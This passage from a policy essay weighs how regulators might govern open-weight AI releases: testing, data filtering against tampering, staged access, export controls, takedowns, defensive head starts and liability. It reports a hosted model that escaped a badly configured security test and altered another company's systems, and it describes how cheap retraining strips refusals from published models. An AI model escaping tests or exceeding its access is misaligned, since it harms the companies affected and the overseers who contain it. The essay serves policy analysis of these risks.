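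Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to hosted models that compete with them. Even so, neither wants a general ban, and both want targeted action against unlawful distillation. Amodei's reply does not explain what should happen to a model that fails its test, which a regulator would have to settle before writing a rule.

The signatories also recommend using the most capable models for the hardest problems and cheaper, specialised ones everywhere else. If most of the benefit comes from the cheaper models, a regulator could preserve most of it by setting conditions only on the most capable ones. Those conditions would do more harm to defenders who need a model as strong as the attackers'.

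### No condition, or a published test

If the regulator sets no condition, each developer decides for itself whether a model is safe to publish. This puts no burden on developers, and it prevents no releases beyond those they would have held back anyway. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish, with minimal testing, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

The American government has largely taken this approach. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary review of advanced AI models but did not publish its terms, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, thinks a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies partly explains the exemption.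 He illustrates its effect with two versions of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a hosted model, got out of a badly configured security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review even though nobody could withdraw it after release.

A regulator can also require developers to test a model before releasing its weights and to publish the results. This discourages careless releases and helps defenders know what to expect. In 2024, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before their weights become widely available. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also focuses on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can do little to monitor an open-weight model afterwards.

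Thinking Machines had its own staff assess its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small for a wide range of harms. Four outside organisations tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and cyberattacks, and attempts by a model to escape control. The company also tested versions it had trained to comply with harmful requests. The tests found little dangerous ability beyond that of existing open-weight models, so the company published the weights. A series of releases that each pass this comparison can still add up to a large increase in risk, as explained in the discussion of marginal risk.

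Testers can remove a model's refusals before running such tests, as Thinking Machines did and as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, so that the tests measure what an attacker would have. This answers critics who say the tests are pointless because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards. MacCarthy gives them a weaker reply, that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out.

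Publishing test results does not stop a developer from releasing a model if it is willing to publish a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore be limited by CAISI's capacity to test models on time. Its budget is $15 million, which is too small to assess models reliably and systematically, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*. Foreign developers would avoid the test unless they wanted something from the American government, such as access to the American market.

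### Requiring safeguards that survive tampering

A regulator could go further and permit release only if the model's safeguards keep working after someone tries to remove them. No developer can currently guarantee this. Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples of refusal. Someone with the weights can train it further on examples of compliance, which usually removes the refusals within minutes at trivial cost. Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users damaged them while adapting a model for ordinary purposes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

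Refusals are fragile because training a model to refuse requests rarely removes its underlying knowledge. This training makes a shallow change to the model's behaviour, and a little more training can bring back the suppressed abilities.

#### Filtering the training data

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons without harming the models' other abilities.

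The filter worked in two stages. The researchers first kept every document that contained fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious ones, about 92 per cent of the main training collection. A small classifier then screened the rest for documents to remove. This filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms.

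They then attacked the models by retraining them on text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The researchers found that this was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after training, and they saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

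The attack used little compute, however. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens required about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A single H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its maximum speed could do that in about nine hours. The gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, and *Deep Ignorance* does not measure how long a filtered model would resist someone like that.

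A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for instance through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that scrambling the model's internal processing of harmful material helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. Filtering is therefore much more useful against a beginner who relies on the model's knowledge than against a team that already has the relevant papers.

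The experiment differs from a real release in other ways too. The models were small, and the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one scored 50 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25. The test covered harmless knowledge related to weapons, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. The researchers also preferred removing too much data to removing too little, so the filtered models may be less useful to biologists.

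#### Problems that remain

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved problems in five groups: choosing training data, training models to resist tampering, testing them under tampering, releasing them in stages, and tracing copies and modified versions. According to the paper, filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and works poorly for narrow topics and for general behaviour such as refusing requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss team tried a form of filtering and found it ineffective.

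Filtering training data may do little to prevent cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. This gap is serious because recent open-weight models are already fairly capable in cybersecurity. No one knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters, or whether they can infer dangerous facts from harmless material. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

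Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. A rule requiring permanent safeguards would amount to a ban on release, because no model could meet it. The regulator could instead specify the attack that a model must withstand. For example, the model might have to remain below the danger threshold after a professional team had spent $1 million retraining it and given it relevant documents. Such a rule would stop attackers with few resources, but it would require testing and leave models with less scientific knowledge. It would not stop well-funded teams or anyone who downloaded a foreign model trained on unfiltered data.

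### Delaying release

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can offer the model through its own servers, see how people misuse it, and correct faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss in this way, because it had published that model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading the larger version of gpt-oss more than 3 million times a month.

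Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages. It would first give monitored access to a limited group, then to the general public, and then let customers adapt the model on the company's servers. It would publish the weights last, and only if the evidence supports doing so. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

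Delaying a release may keep a capability from the public for less time than the delay lasts, because someone else may publish an equivalent in the meantime. At the 1.5 to 3 open-weight substitutes a year estimated earlier, the chance that one appears during a six-month delay is 53 to 78 per cent, so the delay keeps the capability from public release for only three to four months on average. A delay gains almost nothing if an equivalent is already public.

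Delaying the release of a model's weights loses the developer early customers and keeps researchers waiting. The main weakness of a delay is that it does not stop people who can steal the weights, distil the hosted model or wait for a rival's model. A fixed delay also ends whether or not anyone has dealt with the danger. The regulator can avoid this by requiring a new test before publication.

### Releasing in tiers

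A regulator can also vary the terms of access according to what the model can do or who the user is. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks, which would let them release harmless models to everyone while withholding dangerous ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that some weights might eventually be available only to verified users for approved purposes, as some medical databases are now.

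Giving the weights only to verified users keeps them from most attackers, but any approved user could leak them. If each of 100 users had a 1 per cent chance a year of leaking the weights, the chance of a leak within a year would be about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for ten users. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and somebody posted them publicly about a week later.

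The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the weights private and letting approved customers retrain the model on its servers. This provides much of the benefit of open weights, and the developer can still monitor customers and cut them off. But customers depend on the developer and must send it their data, and some could use the retraining service to remove safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed safeguards from a hosted OpenAI model this way, very cheaply.

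Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring large AI companies to release scaled-down versions of their leading models, trained in similar ways and distilled from them. Researchers could then study safety without access to the most capable models. This only works if their findings also hold for the larger models, which is doubtful for abilities that only the larger models have.

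Any tiered system needs someone to check users and decide which purposes are legitimate. Large companies and universities can handle the paperwork more easily than a volunteer programmer or a small foreign hospital, so the checks may exclude many of those who gain most from open weights.

### Refusing release above a threshold

A regulator's strictest option is to refuse release. MacCarthy argues that safety reviews will have no force unless the government bans models that fail them. Refusal keeps the weights from the public unless someone steals them, and the developer can still offer a hosted version under supervision. But users lose privacy and independence, most research on the model is ruled out, and defenders lose a tool they could have run themselves.

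A regulator's refusal to allow a release does not bind foreign developers. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, published an argument that restricting American releases probably would not slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. This objection is strong if a foreign equivalent exists or soon will. It is weaker when the American model is well ahead, because refusal then leaves the world without an open-weight equivalent for some months. China may also become less open, since its officials have reportedly talked with leading developers about limiting the export of weights.

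People can also escape the threshold by modifying a weaker model. Under the EU's AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant. A regulator should therefore apply the threshold to what a model can do after modification.

### Why export rules leave out published weights

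The United States uses export controls to keep dangerous technology from foreigners, but its main regulations generally exclude technology and software that the public can obtain without restriction. Anyone abroad can download a published file, so requiring a licence to send it would achieve little and would burden scientists and publishers whose work is not secret.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration has since cancelled, followed the same principle. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* confirms that the control did not cover open-weight models. A developer would have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to one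 customer abroad, but not to publish them.

The government requires a licence to put working gun files online. It could try to do the same for dangerous weights, although the rule would need safeguards to address the free-speech objections that Vagle considers. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open-source models would be porous and could disrupt useful work. It recommends choosing how to release each model according to its risk.

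It is also unclear how export law applies to hosted models. The June 2026 order against Anthropic treated letting a foreigner use Fable as an export of the model. Under the relevant regulation, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog doubts that access to a hosted model is a "release" in this sense, because most customers never see the weights.

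Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right points. Under the present rules, those can only be steps that publication does not affect. The government can restrict foreign access to the chips and remote computing needed to train a rival model or run a very large one. If the courts accept the reasoning behind the June order, the government can also limit foreign access to hosted models, which would make distillation harder.

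### Acting against hosting platforms

After publication, a regulator can order websites to delete the weights and cloud companies to stop running the model. The usual objection is that such orders would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers, but bad actors abroad would still download the model.

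MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers belonging to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He argues that a ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies would avoid it and attackers would have more trouble finding it. He compares this to bans on guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images, which governments enforce even though some people break them. He thinks the main gap in enforcement is facilities and customers abroad, which he wants to close through cooperation, particularly with China.

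His argument is strongest for very large models. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which someone with a gigabit connection could download in about six hours. Running the model is harder, because most people would have to rent the processors, and a cloud company could refuse. But an attacker could rent them abroad, and some smaller models can run on a personal computer.

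Model weights are more like illegal images than guns, because weights and images are both files that people can copy. Enforcement has made illegal images harder to find but has not eliminated them, and the same would probably be true of weights. Making weights harder to find would help much more if the main danger came from many casual users than if it came from a few determined groups.

Platforms could also remove modified versions of a model without deleting the original. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards, many of them on public websites. Removing altered versions of the most capable models would take away the easiest way for people who cannot disable safeguards themselves to get a model without them, and would do little harm to legitimate users. Safety researchers who use the altered versions would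 need another way to get them.

Gomes warns that restrictions without a supervised alternative push people toward services that nobody monitors. In a survey he cites, 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden public AI tools. The survey concerns workplace rules and does not show how people would respond to a legal ban, but it suggests that prohibition alone would not end demand. He prefers chips that can prove what they are running, which would let regulators detect dangerous uses even if weights were widely distributed. Existing chips would lack this protection for years, and such a system would have to protect users' privacy.

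### Exchanging open releases for legal protection

Leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute has proposed offering companies this protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

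The schedule is a response to China's lead in open weights. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face and American ones for 36.5 per cent. The Manhattan Institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American companies release weights irregularly, which makes it hard to plan around their releases.

Because companies would accept the testing requirement in return for a benefit, the free-speech difficulties would probably be smaller than with an outright ban, as they are with conditions on research grants. But a company that did not want the benefit could ignore the conditions, and so could every foreign developer. A promised release date would also put pressure on evaluators to pass a model, so lawmakers would need to specify that a failed test overrides the schedule.

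The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would suit the scheme. Each would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and unlikely to reveal the company's most valuable work. As Chinese models improve, American models will have to be more capable to compete, so fewer will be suitable unless society becomes better able to withstand misuse.

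## Using the delay to build defences

Delaying a release reduces the danger only if defenders use the extra time. Software makers, hospitals, power companies and vaccine manufacturers would have to do most of the work, and a regulator has little direct control over them. The regulator can still decide who gets a new capability early, pay for defences, and keep a restriction in place until the work is done.

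### Restricting to gain time

Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the main purpose of a restriction should be to gain time. She accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists attack power grids or make pathogens, and that society is not ready for this. But she thinks a government that tried to permanently stop such abilities from spreading would fail, because the cost of reproducing an ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it. A rule for the leading developers can focus on the few largest training runs, but a rule meant to keep a fixed ability from everyone, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover smaller and cheaper computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone who owned a large plot of land became a suspect because soil contains traces of it.

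A regulator can lengthen the preparation window by delaying the date when a capability becomes widely available, or by forecasting the capability earlier so that defenders start before any model has it. Toner considered one window already open when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. For cyberattacks, she suggests training infrastructure operators and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers can use equivalent ones. For biology, she suggests stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

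*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts measures for reducing harm from AI by when they take effect. It takes as given which AI capabilities exist and who has them, and looks at what else society can change. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. For an attack on a power grid, avoidance could include agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, defence could include networks for sharing warnings, and remedy could include spare equipment and rapid repair plans. The scheme also fits biology, where screening DNA orders is avoidance, masks and ventilation are defence, and treatment is remedy.

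These measures act at successive stages, so their effects multiply. If avoidance, defence and remedy each cut the expected harm by a tenth, about 73 per cent of it remains (0.9³). In the earlier worked example, that reduction would be just large enough to make immediate release better than waiting for a test. The gain is smaller when measures share a weakness. For example, an attack that cuts the power may also disable the telephones that repair crews need.

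In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add that a restriction is a single barrier, which one discovery that made training much cheaper could remove. A society that had relied on it would then have no other defences ready. They also cite the history of software security, where automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been free for years. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did because defenders knew their own systems better. They concede that the early internet was painful, and that fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading websites before defences improved.

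They also explain that governments neglect this work because a president can restrict a few companies with one order, whereas better defences need legislation, money and cooperation between agencies and thousands of private organisations. This is a problem for their own proposal, because they expect a restriction to gain a few months at most, and a government they consider slow would have to organise the defences in that time.

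### The case for keeping capabilities from terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that defenders can catch up in the fields that matter most. They would let a dual-use technology spread freely if it helped defenders more than attackers. They would restrict it if it favoured attackers and could cause a catastrophe, as with AI that can help make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while researchers are still looking for a cure. Operators of power and water systems may leave software flaws unfixed for years or decades because the system cannot stop running, the software's maker has closed, or other equipment needs the old version. An attacker needs to find only one of these flaws. A web browser that receives frequent updates is much easier to defend.

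Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore want governments to track advanced chips, and developers to secure their weights and block malicious users, so that terrorists and small hostile states cannot get the most dangerous capabilities. They do not aim to keep AI models from a rival superpower, since security that strict could take years to achieve and would drive away foreign researchers. They consider publishing the weights more dangerous than theft by such a state, because publication would also give them to terrorists, who are far more likely to use a biological weapon.

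Their evidence about old infrastructure is a strong objection to relying on a short window, but it also counts against their remedy. If a water company needs ten years to replace its software, the restriction has to last ten years, but open-weight models have been only four to eight months behind hosted ones. Tracking chips would not make the restriction last that long. Toner notes that export controls can limit who builds the largest computing clusters but can't stop someone from putting eight processors in a basement.

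Toner's approach also fails if defences take too long to build. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. Whether a delay is worth having therefore depends on how long the restriction can last and how long the defence takes to build, and both vary by field.

### Giving defenders a capability first

Staged access means giving a capability to vetted users first and widening access later. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and in 2026 AI companies used staged access to give defenders a head start against cyberattacks. On 7 April Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company set up a defensive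 programme that gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software.

By 22 May, when Anthropic published an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. But when Anthropic itself searched open-source software and reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, many of them volunteers, they had repaired only 75. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. The company concluded that progress now depended on how fast people could check,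 report and repair flaws.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, which the first group had largely lacked. This brought the number with access to about 200, at most about one in a thousand of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers that Anthropic expected to need such tools. The protection reached further, because Anthropic chose organisations whose code many others rely on. For example, a repair by Microsoft also protects its customers once they install it.

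In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a second programme, which had given vetted security teams its Opus and Sonnet models with fewer safeguards. The merged scheme, described in CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, has three levels of access. Infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of finding flaws can apply to use the models for defensive work. Only organisations can apply to use them for authorised test attacks. A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government can test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. The scheme is far more open than Glasswing was, but it still favours organisations that know how to apply and have staff to use the models, so a rural hospital without a security team gains little from it.

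#### What the early access fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the programme had led to more than 9,300 patches (software repairs) by October, and that the figures came from only 33 organisations. That is about one patch for every 14 verified flaws. The share of flaws repaired may be higher, since one patch can repair several flaws and many organisations did not report.

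The record for open-source software is worse. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck analysed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws for a report described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of 5,276 validated flaws in the ledger at the start of November, maintainers had fixed 217, or about 4 per cent. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and marked only 15 flaws as fixed. Garrity's earlier *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found ten flaws still undisclosed after Anthropic's own 90-day limit. The ledger probably understates the repairs, because Anthropic said in May that maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it.

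Some reports also waste maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Garrity adds that attackers have exploited almost none of the flaws Glasswing found. The flaws may have mattered little, or defenders may have fixed them first, but the public record does not show which.

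Companies that repair their own code can patch flaws much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of a security product based on Anthropic's publicly available Opus 4.7 model patched more than 2,100 flaws, more than 9 times as many as volunteers had recorded in the Glasswing ledger after seven months. A regulator that wants open-source software repaired may therefore achieve more by paying maintainers than by giving them a better tool for finding flaws.

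#### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also limited access to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber ability it calls "Critical". Axios reported in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber functions. When it announced the model, OpenAI said it planned to widen access, with less restrictive safeguards, through a programme called Daybreak. Other customers received a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

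In October OpenAI used an unreleased cybersecurity model to search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the search produced 948 working attacks that would give an ordinary user full control of a machine, at a cost of about $1,279 each. During the ten-day search, other contributors repaired more than 100 other flaws of this type. At that pace, repairing the flaws behind all 948 attacks would take about three months if each attack used a different flaw. OpenAI said it was reporting the most serious flaws first and submitting repairs.

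Safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders during an emergency, as Hugging Face's investigators found in July. Commey suggests two remedies. An infrastructure operator could keep an approved model on its own computers, without its weights being published. Alternatively, a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode, authorised for a single case, with secure logs and a later review.

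### The chance of a useful head start

Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers get the same capability. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do. Suppose defenders finish at a yearly rate *m*, attackers find substitutes at a yearly rate *s*, and the developer releases the capability to everyone after *t* years. The probability density for a defender finishing at time *x* is *m*e^(−*mx*), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute by then is e^(−*sx*). Multiplying these and adding up the results for every moment until release gives:

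*m* ÷ (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender would beat the attackers if the release never came. The part in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

Suppose *m* is 2, so that a defender takes six months on average, and *s* is 0.95, Commey's illustrative rate for capable attackers. If the release comes after half a year, each defender's chance of being protected in time is 68 per cent × 77 per cent, or about 52 per cent. Among 1,000 hospitals, about 480 would on average still be unprotected when the head start ended, and attackers could choose their targets from those.

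Making defenders faster helps more than extending the window or slowing attackers. Doubling the defenders' speed raises the chance that defences are ready in time from 52 to 74 per cent. Doubling the window to a year raises it to 64 per cent, and halving the rate at which attackers find substitutes raises it to 57 per cent. Even an unlimited window would give only 68 per cent, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

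A long window can be almost useless if the attackers are fast. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year window gives an 11 per cent chance of a head start. The rates in all these calculations are illustrative. Commey also leaves out failed repairs and leaks from the organisations with early access, both of which would lower the chance.

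### How long defence takes

The time needed to build defences differs between fields by more than any plausible length of the window. When a developer can update its software automatically, the work may take only weeks. Anthropic says that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks on average to patch, although many of the reported flaws remain unpatched. Users then need to install the patch, and by convention researchers wait about 45 days after its release before publishing details of the flaw, which brings the total to roughly two months. Software makers are trying to shorten the process. Oracle, a large supplier of business software, has started releasing critical security patches monthly, according to The Hacker News (2026).

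Even in widely used software, attackers can exploit the delay before a repair reaches users. Hackaday describes a Linux flaw, reported by a researcher at Anthropic, that could let an attacker take over some servers without logging in. Developers fixed the kernel in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main versions of Linux, still had the flaw on 31 October. A security researcher counted about 2.1 million servers that attackers could potentially reach and saw signs that somebody was already looking for vulnerable ones. Hackaday had seen no mass attacks by early November. Publishing a repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so a defender who installs it late may be worse off than before anyone found the flaw.

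Critical infrastructure takes much longer to fix. Operators may have to test each change against equipment that must run all day, and sometimes no supplier is left to write the fix. They can instead add protection around the old software. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, proposes models trained on a grid's normal behaviour that would flag unusual activity before it damages equipment. Physical damage is also slow to repair, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that some large grid transformers can take years to replace. Nouri wants governments to provide tested tools and instructions to small utilities, schools and local authorities, which could not develop such defences themselves.

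Pandemic response is slower still in one respect, because nobody can make a vaccine for a new pathogen before knowing what it is. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines that December. Roughly half the world's people had completed a first course about a year later. The G7 governments have since backed a target of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. If cases kept doubling every week, an outbreak would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Masks, ventilation and early detection therefore have to limit the spread until a vaccine arrives.

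The table puts rough defence times into Commey's formula, with attackers again finding substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year.

| Task | Assumed average time | Chance of finishing first, six-month window | Chance of finishing first, two-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing software that updates automatically | 2 months | 84 per cent | 86 per cent |
| Producing a vaccine and giving it to half the world | 2 years | 18 per cent | 33 per cent |
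| Replacing old software in infrastructure | 5 years | 8 per cent | 16 per cent |

The vaccine figures are too optimistic. The formula allows some chance of finishing within days, which no vaccine programme could do, and for an unknown pathogen the work cannot start until after the attack. The infrastructure row uses an average of five years, which is within the range of years or decades that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

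### When a window of months is enough

A window of months is enough when a few organisations can make the repair, everyone else receives it automatically, and the repair removes the weakness. Browsers and the largest cloud services come close to meeting these conditions. At Commey's rate for attackers, defenders who need three months on average have about a 74 per cent chance of using a six-month window successfully. As a rough guide, a regulator could treat a window as adequate only if it is at least twice as long as the defence normally takes. It should also check that the important users have installed the repair, since the number of flaws found or patches written is a poor measure of who is protected.

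If a defence takes longer to build than the delay allows, the regulator should start before the capability exists. Suppose an infrastructure operator needs five years on average and expects a six-month window, which gives it an 8 per cent chance of finishing before attackers obtain the capability. Extending the window by 18 months raises the chance to 16 per cent. Starting 18 months before the capability appears raises it to about 32 per cent, because attackers cannot obtain a substitute before the capability exists. This supports Toner's emphasis on forecasting. Starting early works only for defences that don't need the new capability, such as replacing unsupported software.

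Some protections also work against flaws that nobody has found yet. Anthropic recommends secure default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed records of network activity, because these do not depend on a particular patch arriving in time. An operator can also disconnect its most dangerous equipment from the internet or keep the ability to run it by hand. Governments can likewise build vaccine factories and buy masks without knowing which pathogen will come.

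Someone also has to decide which flaws to repair first. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives flaws found with AI, verifies them, and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders in order of priority. Commey notes that the announcement included no repair times or measure of harm prevented. A regulator could require both, and could prioritise systems whose failure would kill people over those that are merely easy to fix.

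A restriction with a fixed end date may expire before defenders have done anything. Commey recommends tying wider release to milestones, such as tested patches, protection for specified systems, and help for organisations that cannot install patches alone. The regulator would need to verify the milestones independently, because a developer eager to sell may declare them complete too early, and one that profits from exclusive access may never declare them complete.

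If somebody else publishes an equivalent capability before the milestones are met, the milestones no longer serve a purpose. The regulator should immediately give access to defenders who had not yet qualified, provide people to help them use it, and put emergency money into backup systems and repair crews. It should also keep restricting whatever an attacker still needs, such as made-to-order DNA for a biological weapon. For a cyberattack there may be nothing left to restrict, so hospitals and power companies need plans for operating while their computers are down.

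## Giving the regulator legal powers, and limiting them

A regulator can demand a test, delay a release or shut down a hosted model only if a law lets it. The same law can let officials punish a company they dislike, or let a company's lobbyists decide what the rules leave out. Legislators therefore have to settle how early and how fast the regulator may act, and who can stop it.

### When each power takes effect

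| Power | When it takes effect | Use against a hosted model | Use against an open-weight model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | After harm | Gives the provider a reason to prevent and stop misuse | Gives the developer a reason for care only before release | No company can pay for a catastrophe |
| Reporting and audit | Before and after release | The regulator learns of misuse while the provider can still respond | Useful before release; afterwards it mainly helps defenders | Information alone stops nothing |
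| Approval before release | Before the public has access | The regulator can set conditions and revise them | The regulator decides before the irreversible step | Slow, and harmless models wait too |
| Emergency order | Within hours | The provider can cut off users at once | Works only before publication | Officials may act on thin evidence |

Approval also shifts the burden of proof from victims, who bear it under liability, to the company, so a lack of evidence counts against it. Since 1962, for example, American drug makers have had to show that a medicine is effective as well as safe before they sell it.

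### Why liability is weak here

Liability lets people who suffer harm sue, makes companies careful through the threat of damages, and doesn't require officials to decide in advance what is safe. But a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion. A company worth $10 billion faces an expected loss of only $10 million, or 1 per cent of the social loss. If a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk, society would gain $500 million from it and the company $5 million, so a company that counted only its own money would not pay for it.

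The gap is smaller for larger companies. A company worth $1 trillion would in theory face the whole expected loss, but the victims would have to prove that its model caused the harm, often after a stranger had altered the model and carried out the attack. If they had a one in ten chance of winning, the company's expected loss would fall to $100 million.

Compulsory insurance helps a little. American nuclear operators each buy about $500 million of cover and must contribute to a shared fund after an accident, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. If the $10 billion company had to buy that much cover at a fair price, its expected cost would rise from $10 million to $26 million, still less than 3 per cent of the social loss.

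The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. In the example, the company escapes $990 million of the expected loss. If the same carelessness had a 10 per cent chance of causing a minor accident, a court could make up for that sum by awarding $9.9 billion when the accident happened, nearly everything the company owns. If the chance were 1 per cent, the award would have to be $99 billion, which the company could not pay. Weil's proposal therefore suits dangers that cause frequent minor accidents, such as careless handling of cyberattack tools, better than a danger whose first accident may be a pandemic.

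### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government had no law for approving AI models, so it used an emergency power under export law. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way to make Fable identify software flaws. In one case Fable also wrote code that exploited a flaw.

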